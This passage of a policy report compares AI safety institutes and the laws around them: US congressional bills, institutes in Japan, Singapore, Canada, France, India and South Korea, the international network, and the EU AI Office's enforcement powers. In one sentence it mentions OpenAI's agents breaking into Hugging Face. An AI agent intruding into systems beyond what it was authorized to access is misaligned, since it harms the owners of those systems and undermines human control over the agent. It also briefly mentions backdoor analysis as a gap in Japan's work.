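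| Special hiring | A separate section expands hiring of technical experts | Up to 15 experts | No limit on numbers | No clause |
| Expiry | None in the section on the center | After 5 years | After 3 years | None |

The hiring clauses in H.R. 9363 and the June draft would let the secretary appoint technical experts outside the ordinary rules and pay them up to what the vice president earns, a little under $300,000. That is well above the usual federal limit and would narrow the pay gap with industry but not close it. H.R. 9363 allows only 15 such appointments, so most of the center's staff would not benefit.

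### What the clauses would protect

None of these texts would have kept Collin Burns in his job. Unless a statute limits dismissal, the official who appoints someone can normally dismiss that person too. H.R. 9363 requires the director to be qualified and have relevant experience, but a secretary could still replace one qualified person with another. S. 3952 gives a director even less protection because it doesn't create the post.

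The bills also would not have prevented the halt to publication in June. Under H.R. 9363, the director "may" publish evaluations as the director sees fit. This wording gives the decision to the director, not the White House, and a determined director could cite it. But the secretary can dismiss the director, who therefore has a strong reason to follow instructions.

The same bill's confidentiality clause could also limit what the center publishes, because information from a developer could not become public without that developer's consent. A critical report on an unreleased American model might therefore need the developer's agreement. The center can download and test Chinese open-weight models without permission, so the clause could make it permanently easier to publish on Chinese models than on American ones.

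S. 3952 is stricter still. It lets companies decide which of their information is confidential, and allows only the company and the center to see that information. This should reassure developers who worry that the center will pass information to the export-control bureau, which is also in the Commerce Department. Read literally, the bill would also stop the center from sharing the information with the NSA, whose help it may need to interpret the results.

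A statute would prevent a commerce secretary from closing the center by announcement, and S. 3952 and H.R. 9363 would both keep it in NIST. H.R. 9363 would let the secretary commission a study on moving the center or making it a separate agency, but not make either change without Congress. The bill would also require the director to evaluate advanced models from the United States and from adversaries. But it sets no minimum number, and American companies could still refuse access, so a hostile secretary could comply while doing very little.

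Another clause in H.R. 9363 addresses the center's weak position within the government. It would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy and allow the director to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The clause would have given the center a stronger claim to a role in the classified testing framework. It would be hard to enforce, though, because someone outside government would probably struggle to sue over who attended a White House meeting. The bills also do not forbid the center's staff from reporting informally to White House officials, as staff reportedly began doing this year.

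A statute would make the center's name harder to change, at least in law. An executive order cannot amend a statutory name, but officials can use a different one in practice, as the administration did when it began calling the Department of Defense the Department of War. All three texts that create a center use "AI" or "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, and none uses the name it has had since the autumn.

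### Authorized money

The bills would authorize funding for the center but, with one exception, would not provide it. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and it could appropriate much less than a bill authorizes. It can also end a body's funding while leaving its statute in place, as it did with its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

The exception is the Great American AI Act draft, which would let the center charge licensed auditors and large developers fees, up to the cost of its work, and spend the proceeds without a new appropriation. This would protect the center from annual budget fights better than any sum authorized in the other bills. The fees would be compulsory, so developers could not withhold them to punish the center for an unwelcome finding. But the sponsors did not keep these fees when they split the package. H.R. 9363 has no fees, and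 the FRONTIER Act's fees cover only the registration of developers.

The expiry dates limit the protection further. H.R. 9363's section on the center would end five years after enactment. The center might then continue under NIST's general powers, as it does now, but a secretary who wanted to close it could argue that Congress had meant it to be temporary. The expiry date would also force Congress to revisit the center's mandate, which may be useful in a field that changes quickly.

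### The arguments in Congress

Supporters such as Obernolte want a center that survives changes of administration and has enough staff to do its job. OpenAI also favours a stronger center. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* quotes support for S. 3952 from the Software & Information Industry Association and from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation. Companies have good reason to support this kind of bill, because it would give them a stable office with technical expertise and no power to punish them. Their support therefore does not show that they would accept compulsory testing.

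The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on 25 June, and the main disagreement was over resources. Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill". The committee's record of the meeting lists two more withdrawn amendments, one on funding from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, and one from Obernolte to remove the limit on expert appointments. The members seem to have worried more that a larger sum would lose the bill votes later than about whether the center needed the money.

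A statute with a narrow list of functions could slow changes to the center's work, such as Lutnick's addition of foreign model evaluation in a press statement. H.R. 9363 largely avoids this problem by allowing the director to take any other action needed for the center's broad purposes. The June draft has the opposite problem because it lists 27 duties, from licensing auditors to studying how government could use AI against fraud. If Congress appropriated much less than $100 million, the director would have to neglect some of them, and the statute would give little guidance on which.

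The most heated dispute has been over preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. The June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no end date. It would block new state requirements for developers on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting where these concern catastrophic risks. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, prefers uniform national rules to different ones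 in fifty states.

Codifying the center doesn't require preemption, and H.R. 9363 doesn't include it. The unanimous committee vote suggests that a bill about the center alone is much easier to pass. But members who want preemption may prefer to keep both in one package, because support for the center can attract votes for the rest.

Perhaps the best reason to wait is that a statute passed now could lock in a mandate written for voluntary testing. Obernolte's bill dates from June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before calls for compulsory rules grew louder. It gives the director no regulatory power and bars every level of government from using the information developers share with the center to regulate the related activity. If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, and the center then found a serious danger in a model a company had volunteered for testing,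 the company could argue that the commerce secretary was not allowed to use the finding in an emergency order.

Congress could prevent this by adding an emergency exception to the confidentiality clause, so codification itself is not the problem. Removing the confidentiality protection altogether could make companies less willing to volunteer their models. An exception limited to imminent catastrophic risks would probably reduce cooperation less, especially if another law already required developers to report such dangers.

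### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of the bills has become law. S. 3952 went to the Senate Commerce Committee in February and was still there in July, according to *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page on the bill tracker PolicySoup. H.R. 9363 has gone further, but the American Institute of Physics page *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists committee approval in June as its latest step. The Great American AI Act remains a discussion draft. The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

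The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but H.R. 9363 would need committee approval again. The annual defence bill may offer a last chance, since Congress used it to pass the National AI Initiative Act in 2020. In November, however, the additions under discussion mainly concerned AI chip exports.

Democrats won both chambers in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the source of those figures, also cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

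Other members have announced plans. On 19 November, two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline for AI safety legislation. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the legislation as broad. Pramila Jayapal, a progressive Democrat, wants a new federal authority to charter AI companies and manage government testing, funded by charter fees. Her plan is still a framework, not a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The authority would be far more powerful than the center because high-risk systems would need federal approval before release.

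Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to use outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, and the department could ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on private evaluators for compulsory reviews. If Congress adopts that approach, it will still have to decide whether the center should check the evaluators' work, develop their methods or continue to run only voluntary tests.

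Democratic leaders have said more about oversight than about the center. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee, but on 1 December he lost the leadership contest to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the timing uncertain under divided government. Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so an act on the center will need either Trump's signature or a substantial number of Republican votes.

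## Institutes housed in existing bodies: Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and India

Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and India also set up their institutes without passing a law. Each government gave most of the work to existing bodies, so it built less from scratch than Britain had. This made the institutes cheap and quick to start, but left several with few staff of their own.

| Country | Founding decision | Where the institute sits | Early money | First tasks |
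|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Prime minister's instruction, December 2023; launch by ministries, 14 February 2024 | IPA, a public computing agency | ¥380 million in a 2024 supplementary budget | Standards and methods for evaluation; work with foreign institutes |
| Singapore | Designation of an existing centre, May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million grant to the centre, from 2022 | Evaluation; safe design of models; reliability of AI content |
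| Canada | Announcement by the industry minister, November 2024 | Industry ministry, with research run by two other bodies | C$50 million over five years | Research on AI risks |
| France | Government announcement, 31 January 2025 | Four existing bodies under joint coordination | Members' own budgets | National security risks; help with regulation; evaluation |
| India | Announcement by the IT minister, 30 January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, with universities and companies as partners | Part of the mission's budget | Research suited to Indian society and languages |

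### Japan: an institute that writes guides

At a meeting of the government's AI Strategy Council in December 2023, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of a Japanese institute. It opened eight weeks later inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry, METI. IPA has its own statute and was best known for computer-security advice and national examinations for IT engineers. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists three provisional tasks: studying standards for safety evaluation, studying how to carry it out, and working with foreign institutes. The list does not include testing companies' models.

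The director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurance group Sompo and still works there as chief data officer. Digital Watch reports that many of the institute's members, including some of its leaders, also keep jobs in industry and work at the institute part-time. This gives the institute up-to-date knowledge of how businesses use AI, though it is a little inconsistent with the government's description of the institute as a neutral third party. The conflict of interest would be more serious if Murakami worked for a company that builds frontier models.

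According to the institute's description of itself (J-AISI, 2026), a council led by the Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates policy across government, reviews AI safety policy, while a steering committee chaired by Murakami assesses projects. Twelve ministries and agencies now take part, up from ten in the first year, along with IPA and four research organizations. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) calls the institute a "virtual organization" and says that its members' differing rules for handling information are a problem. It also says that limits on civil servants' pay make it hard to recruit.

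The institute's early work suited its host. In September 2024 it published a guide to what evaluators should look for in an AI system and another on red-teaming. It also matched the terms in Japan's AI guidelines for business with those in NIST's risk framework, so companies could see how the two fitted together. Its definition of AI safety included fairness, privacy and transparency. Britain, by contrast, dropped bias from its own institute's remit nine days after the status report came out.

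The Japanese government was not satisfied with these results. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a set of Cabinet Office slides from April on strengthening the institute, says that the institute could not build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. It had not become the leader of the national laboratories with expertise in AI safety, and only used their results. It did no analysis of hidden back doors in models or of attempts to influence users' beliefs. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of people and money, and concluded that the institute had ended up only writing guides for companies.

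This seems slightly harsh, because J-AISI's *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）* records that the institute had by then released an open-source tool and data for testing AI systems. But the Cabinet Office knew about the tool and gave the institute little credit for it, because NEC and other contractors had done the work.

### Did the AI Promotion Act change the institute?

Japan's parliament passed the country's first general law on AI in May 2025. The law has 28 articles, only one of which is in substance addressed to companies, and it sets no penalties, according to One Asia Lawyers Group's legal newsletter *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026). The law set up an AI Strategic Headquarters and required the government to adopt a basic plan for AI. It did not create the institute or give it powers, so the institute still depends on its place inside IPA.

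The act affected the institute indirectly. It allows the government to investigate harmful uses of AI, and the Cabinet Office wants the institute to give technical help with those investigations. The basic plan also gave ministers a regular occasion to decide what the institute should become. In December 2025, Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that a draft of the plan would double the institute's staff. A week later the new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told her ministers to aim for 200 people, on a par with Britain. The cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December. Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) links the promised increase to public anxiety about the technology.

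The institute is still well short of 200 people. It had about 30 staff in January 2025 and 31 in April 2026, counting people on loan from IPA and the research institute RIKEN. The Cabinet Office's roadmap calls for 60 by the end of the 2026 financial year and 100 by 2028, half of what Takaichi ordered. The comparison with Britain also depends on who is counted. The slides list more than 200 people at Britain's institute in September 2025 but classify only 90 of them as experts, which may explain why the New York Times gave a total of roughly 100.

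The institute's funding grew faster than its staff. A supplementary budget for the 2025 financial year provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute, 23 times the previous year's ¥380 million. At the exchange rate in the slides, this is about $59 million, nearly six times the American center's annual budget. Some of the money goes to another laboratory to study the safety of robots that work alongside people, and a supplementary budget does not guarantee the same sum next year.

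On the day of Takaichi's order, a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party had asked for more lasting changes. It wanted staff on loan from every ministry, salaries above civil-service rates, and regular grants from both METI and the Cabinet Office. It also wanted the Cabinet Office to share formal responsibility for the institute's work. The government could start on the request for staff at once, and in February 2026 it began asking ministries for 13 people. According to the slides, sharing responsibility with the Cabinet Office requires a change in the law. J-AISI's chart of July 2026 still showed IPA under METI and the Digital Agency, the ministry for online government, which had gained its share of responsibility in 2025.

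In Japan, a prime minister could therefore create the institute and change its priorities without new legislation, and needed parliament only to approve the extra money in a budget. Changing the formal supervision of its host, IPA, would require amending the law, so IPA's statute protects the host more than it protects the institute.

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which the cabinet adopted on 14 July, moved the institute's remit further towards security. It calls for the institute to evaluate frontier models proactively to deter events that threaten national security, collect information on how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks, and help share information in a crisis. The plan promises more technical experts but gives no number. Its promises carry more weight than a minister's speech because the plan comes from a process required by statute.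 But the cabinet can revise them, and it replaced the first plan after less than seven months.

On 27 November a government panel outlined amendments to Japan's AI law that would introduce penalties and require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. If parliament passes the amendments, someone will have to judge whether those measures work. The institute is an obvious candidate to provide the technical advice, which would bring it closer to regulation than it has been so far.

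### How much of this is the host's doing?

According to the Cabinet Office, Japan's institute wrote guides because that was all it could manage with 31 people, many of them part-time. It may also have written them because IPA is the sort of agency that writes guides, or because its founding tasks included studies of standards and methods.

The new funding should help show which explanation is better. If the institute has 100 staff in 2028 and regularly tests frontier models, the shortage of resources was probably the main cause. If it has the staff but still mostly produces guidance, the case for imprinting is stronger. The first plans give some support to each explanation. Five of the 13 borrowed officials would work on industry guidelines, data quality and certification, and three would work on security. But the roadmap also includes tests of whether models can help someone make chemical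 or biological weapons.

In the presentation *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革*, IPA executive 俣野 (2026) lists the jobs the agency has gained since 2024, which include investing in semiconductor and AI businesses and guaranteeing their debts. The same public body therefore houses the people who examine AI for dangers and the people who put public money into the industry. Nothing suggests that this has changed any of the institute's findings, but an institute with its own legal identity would not have this problem in the same form.

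Funding also passes through several bodies. A diagram from Japan's Cabinet Office shows money for one programme on AI agents and benchmarks going to METI, then to IPA for the institute, and then to private contractors. The programme's stated aim is to raise private investment in AI by building guides and tests that companies can trust. The Cabinet Office now describes the institute's overall purpose similarly, as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Under that purpose, safety work mainly serves adoption. A test that discouraged companies from using a popular model would be harder to justify, even if its results were correct.

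### Singapore and Canada: research first

In May 2024, at the time of the Seoul summit, Singapore's government designated an existing organisation, the Digital Trust Centre, as the country's AI safety institute. The centre is a government-funded research centre at Nanyang Technological University, although Digital Watch describes it as a government body. Its S$50 million grant began in 2022, so the figure cannot be taken as the cost of the AI safety institute. The grant originally supported research on technologies that let people share and use data without having to trust one another completely.

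The designation made the centre newly responsible for evaluating AI systems, designing safer ones, checking AI-generated content and advising on policy. Academics can do all of this well, but they are less suited to work with classified information, and a university centre has no natural role in deciding whether a model should be released. Singapore partly makes up for this by having its media and technology regulator, IMDA, work alongside the centre. In November 2024 IMDA ran a red-teaming contest on how models behave in different Asian languages and cultures, a subject that British and American testers had largely neglected.

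Canada divided the work more formally. François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, launched its institute, CAISI, in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The American center has used the same initials since June 2025. Canada's institute is part of the industry ministry, but its research is split into two streams. CIFAR, a research charity that already ran much of Canada's national AI strategy, funds projects that academics propose. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, carries out projects that the government chooses.

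CIFAR usually finds good researchers and gives them grants, so a large part of Canada's institute works like a research council. This suits long-term research questions, such as how to make a model's reasoning easier to check, and researchers in Montreal and Toronto were already strong on these. Grants are much less useful for testing a model that a developer offers for three weeks before release. The government-directed stream could in principle do this testing, but it shares a budget of about C$10 million a year with the rest of the institute.

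Digital Watch lists support for the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act among the Canadian institute's purposes. That bill died in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued. The institute's existence did not depend on the bill, and it continued without it, much as the American institute continued after Biden's order ended.

### France and India: coordination without a new body

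France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) consists entirely of existing bodies. When the government announced the institute on 31 January 2025, it said it was not creating a new legal structure. INESIA brings together the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), the computer-science institute Inria, the national metrology and testing laboratory (LNE), and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. Each keeps its own staff, budget and superiors.

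Two offices coordinate them: the economy ministry's directorate for business and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister and also oversees ANSSI. So national security risks came first in INESIA's mandate, ahead of support for regulation and the evaluation of models' performance. Britain renamed its institute two weeks later to move it towards security, which France didn't have to do because its security officials were in charge from the beginning.

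INESIA also differs in its second task, supporting regulation. The EU's AI Act already applied to France, so French testers could expect their methods to be useful to a regulator. In Japan, by contrast, companies could ignore the institute's guides without penalty. Slides from Japan's Cabinet Office group France with the EU under a model based on law and market rules. This grouping reflects that difference but oversimplifies INESIA, which a defence secretariat coordinates.

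India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the country's institute the day before France announced its own. It falls under the "Safe and Trusted" AI part of the IndiaAI Mission, a large public programme for computing power, data, training and start-ups. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* describes a hub-and-spoke model in which universities, research institutes and companies carry out the projects. The work is meant to reflect India's social and linguistic diversity and to use Indian data.

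There is a good argument for this choice. A model can refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a less common language, and a laboratory in London is unlikely to notice an insult that depends on caste. But a hub that mainly distributes projects learns less about frontier models than one that tests them, and the mission's main purpose is to spread the use of AI.

### Can a networked institute have a reputation?

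Carpenter argued that agencies gain freedom when outsiders believe they have skills nobody else can supply. That reputation is hard for a networked institute to earn, because the skills belong to its members. ANSSI, for example, was a respected cybersecurity agency long before INESIA existed. If ANSSI finds a flaw in a model, most experts will credit it rather than INESIA.

An AI safety institute can also get credit for another body's work, as happened in Japan. The National Institute of Informatics built data for making Japanese-language models safer, and the AI safety institute supplied it to other countries under its own name. Foreign officials could reasonably have formed a higher opinion of the safety institute than the Cabinet Office held. Such a reputation helps the safety institute get invited to meetings, but it is fragile, because a developer that sends engineers to discuss an unreleased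 model will soon find out whether the institute's own staff can do the work.

In October 2025 Anthropic's chief executive called on Takaichi, and the company signed a memorandum with Japan's institute on the same day. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, they agreed to share information on evaluations, develop tools and exchange views on where AI was heading. The summary does not mention early access to models. Six months later, Anthropic gave Mythos to the British institute and to no other government body outside the United States. The memorandum and the institute's name were evidently not enough to get Japan the same access, though security concerns and diplomacy may explain Anthropic's choice as well as technical skill does.

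A networked institute can probably earn its own reputation in two ways. It can become the best source on a subject its members do not cover separately, as Japan and Singapore have tried to do with tests in several languages. Or it can become known as a reliable coordinator that quickly gets ministers an answer from four agencies. This second reputation matters mostly to officials and will be barely visible to the public.

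Because INESIA is not a separate body, its four members would keep their laboratories and most of their experts if a French government lost interest in it. The name and the habit of working together would be lost, but France would lose much less skill than Britain would by closing its institute. But this structure also makes INESIA easier to abandon, because few people's jobs depend on it.

### The international network and its change of name

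The smaller institutes get part of their standing from one another. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the American institute then organized a network. Some accounts therefore date the network to May and others to November, when it held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not join. India is not a member either, although it hosted a global AI summit in February 2026.

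The San Francisco meeting adopted a mission statement and divided the work into three tracks. J-AISI's status report lists these as the risks of synthetic content, joint testing of models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. Japan and Singapore led the discussion of multilingual testing. Joint testing especially helps small institutes, because they can learn a method by using it alongside a better-equipped partner.

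After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute gave the new name in a statement on 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published the next day, adds that Britain would coordinate the network. It attributes the change of name to "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development, but does not explain what was wrong with the old name.

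The most likely reason for the change is that the two largest members had already stopped using the word "safety". Most members with an institute had not, and the institutes in Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea still had the word in their names. The new name does also suit members such as the EU, whose AI Office is a regulator.

The American and British governments described the same meeting differently. NIST, whose center hosted it, spoke of reflecting "American values" and countering "authoritarian influence", phrases the British release did not use. NIST also noted that the members' preliminary consensus had much in common with its center's work, including a draft guide to automated testing. Britain's AI minister spoke mostly of trust. The wording was loose enough that both governments could support the same programme, even though the American government disliked talk of safety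 and the British government still promoted it.

That programme is fairly technical. The network later met in Seoul to continue its work on best practice, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* records. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which Singapore's institute hosts, covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. These are cheap to run in large numbers and easy to repeat on different models, though they have limits. The members chose the subject because new evaluators outside the AI companies are likely to start with such tests.

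Agreed methods should make results from the Japanese and Canadian institutes easier to compare, and a small institute can adopt them without a large research team. However, they do not give institutes access to models for testing. Britain was coordinating the network in September 2026 when it failed to get early access to Mythos 5.1, reportedly because of another member's government.

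## Where a law followed: South Korea and the European Union

In both South Korea and the European Union, the executive set up a body to study advanced AI, and a broad AI law then gave that body a legal basis. Supporters of the British and American institutes still want their own legislatures to provide one. The two laws differ greatly in how much pressure they allow the authorities to put on developers, but under both, each body still answers to the same political superiors as before.

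### South Korea: an institute a month older than its act

At the time of the Seoul summit in May 2024, the Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced an AI safety institute at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state laboratory. Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) quotes him as saying the government could not ignore "our anxiety over associated risks". The institute opened on 27 November in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). Its first director was Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security.

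The institute started with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to have 18 by January and eventually about 30. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* linked the staff shortage to the decision to make the institute an ETRI affiliate. For comparison, the newspaper put the British institute's staff at about 130, some reportedly earning up to 200 million won (about $140,000) a year.

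On 26 December 2024 the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, members had introduced 20 AI bills since June, and a subcommittee merged them in November. The act combined a national strategy, support for the AI industry and rules for companies, and only one article covered the institute.

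Putting the Korean institute in the same bill as support for data centres and start-ups, which few politicians oppose, probably helped the bill pass. The act had what the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls "bipartisan agreement", even though President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on 3 December and the Assembly had impeached him on the 14th. In Washington, proposals to override state laws have made a package that includes the American center harder to pass.

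The institute faced its hardest political test in June 2025, before the act took effect, when Lee Jae-myung of the rival party became president. It stayed open without a statute in force, as the American institute had after a change of government five months earlier. But the Assembly had already passed the act, so closing the Korean institute would have meant ignoring or repealing part of a new law.

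### What the act gives the Korean institute

English-language accounts differ on whether the act obliges the government to have an institute. ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation, writes in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that Article 12 "establishes" the institute. Lee writes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) that the act "called for" the science minister to establish, designate or operate such bodies. The Korean text appears only to allow the minister to operate an institute, not to require it. If so, a minister could close the institute without breaking the law.

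A comparison with the AI Policy Center suggests that the safety institute exists mainly because a minister decided to open it in 2024. The act provides for the center in the article before the institute's, but the center did not exist when the Assembly passed the act. In July 2026, six months after the act took effect, Lee reported that the government had still not dealt with setting it up.

According to ITIF's summary of Article 12, the institute analyses risks, develops standards and technology for safety evaluation, and cooperates with other countries. These tasks are close to those the government originally gave it. ITIF wanted the Assembly to also empower the institute to test models already in use in sensitive sectors and publish the results. It considered such tests a better guide to danger than the amount of computing used to train a model, which triggers the act's safety duties.

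This summary leaves out some of the institute's work. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Vision & Mission* lists support for Korean AI companies as one of three main aims, and its *AI Safety Policy* adds consulting and work on national security risks. So the statute has not confined the institute to a short list of tasks. But the act reserves no money for the institute, which has to compete each year for a share of the government's AI budget. The government planned to triple that budget to 10.1 trillion won in 2026.

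The act gives enforcement powers to the ministry, whose officials can inspect a company's premises, demand records and order it to stop breaking the rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A company whose system exceeds a computing threshold must assess and reduce the system's risks and report to the ministry. The draft decree of November 2025 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 order.

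The largest administrative fine under the act is 30 million won (about $20,000), which Lee considers too small to matter to most medium-sized or large companies. The ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least a year after the act took effect.

According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the same minister enforces the act and operates the institute. The institute's experts are the obvious people to help the ministry judge companies' safety reports, and in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, Asia News Network expected the institute to oversee assessments of safety and trust. A developer that shares an unreleased model with the institute might therefore wonder whether the ministry's inspectors will learn the results.

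The law also leaves the executive free to change how the institute operates and to reorganize the bodies it works with. The ministry set the institute's operating rules in a decree, which the government can change without a vote in the Assembly. The institute's policy page describes work with the safety and trust subcommittee of the National AI Committee, a body under the president. In September 2025 the government enlarged and renamed that committee by decree. ITIF lists eight subcommittees from that month, and none has "safety" or "trust" in its name.

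The Assembly then accepted the change. The table of contents of the amended act, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), uses the committee's new name. American senators similarly rewrote their bill to match Howard Lutnick's name for the US center.

### Brussels: an office that is legally the Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office to prepare for the AI Act. Negotiators had reached a political agreement on the act in December 2023, but the EU had not yet adopted it. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect in February "as a matter of urgency", so that preparations could begin. The act entered into force in August. The AI Office was meant from the beginning to help enforce rules, whereas Britain's founding paper had ruled out a regulatory role for its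 institute two months before the decision.

The decision made the Office part of DG CONNECT, the directorate-general responsible for digital policy, and subject to its annual management plan. Officials came from DG CONNECT, and the money came from an existing EU programme. According to a footnote, the Office is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules, a category that includes the EU's publications office.

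The Office was to build tests for general-purpose models and investigate possible violations, but also to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and help make the EU more competitive. It has some of the same tension as the Japanese and Korean institutes, whose work also includes helping the industry they examine.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to make the AI Office an independent EU body with legal personality, meaning that it could sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. The final act instead defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and provides that any reference to the Office means the Commission. The Office is therefore not a separate body in law, and it existed before the act, so White & Case is mistaken in listing it among the "entirely new bodies" that the act creates.

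EU law is one reason for this arrangement. Since the 1958 Meroni case, the Court of Justice has limited the transfer of broad discretionary powers to bodies that the EU treaties do not provide for. The court took a more relaxed view in 2014, when it upheld the emergency powers of the EU's securities regulator, so an independent AI agency was possible. But its powers would have needed careful limits, and giving it a board, a budget and a home city would have taken time. The Commission already enforced the EU's rules for large online platforms from inside DG CONNECT and could do the same for AI.

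### The powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act gives EU bodies their strongest powers over general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and serve as the basis for many products. Providers must document these models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Providers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

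These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

An investigation can start with a request for documents. If the documents don't settle whether a company has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to help and demand access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an investigation by alerting the Office to a dangerous model.

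If the Office's evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce that risk. It can also ask the company to restrict the model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission makes such a request, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

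The act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that fails to carry them out. It can also fine a provider that breaks its duties under the act, gives false information or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas the same company would risk about $20,000 in Korea. Lee compares the Korean fine with a European maximum of €35 million, but that figure comes from the act's rules on prohibited uses of AI.

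The company can answer the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine and can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. These safeguards take time, so a fine is a poor way to deal with a danger that could cause harm within days.

The powers also don't cover models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, because the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes them. The Office can therefore demand access to a model on sale in Europe, but it generally needs the developer's voluntary cooperation to get access before deployment, which the British institute also seeks. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next models for handling images and text there, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

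### Permanent functions, political superiors

Comparing the two bodies with the British institute, which has no statute, makes it easier to see what each law added.

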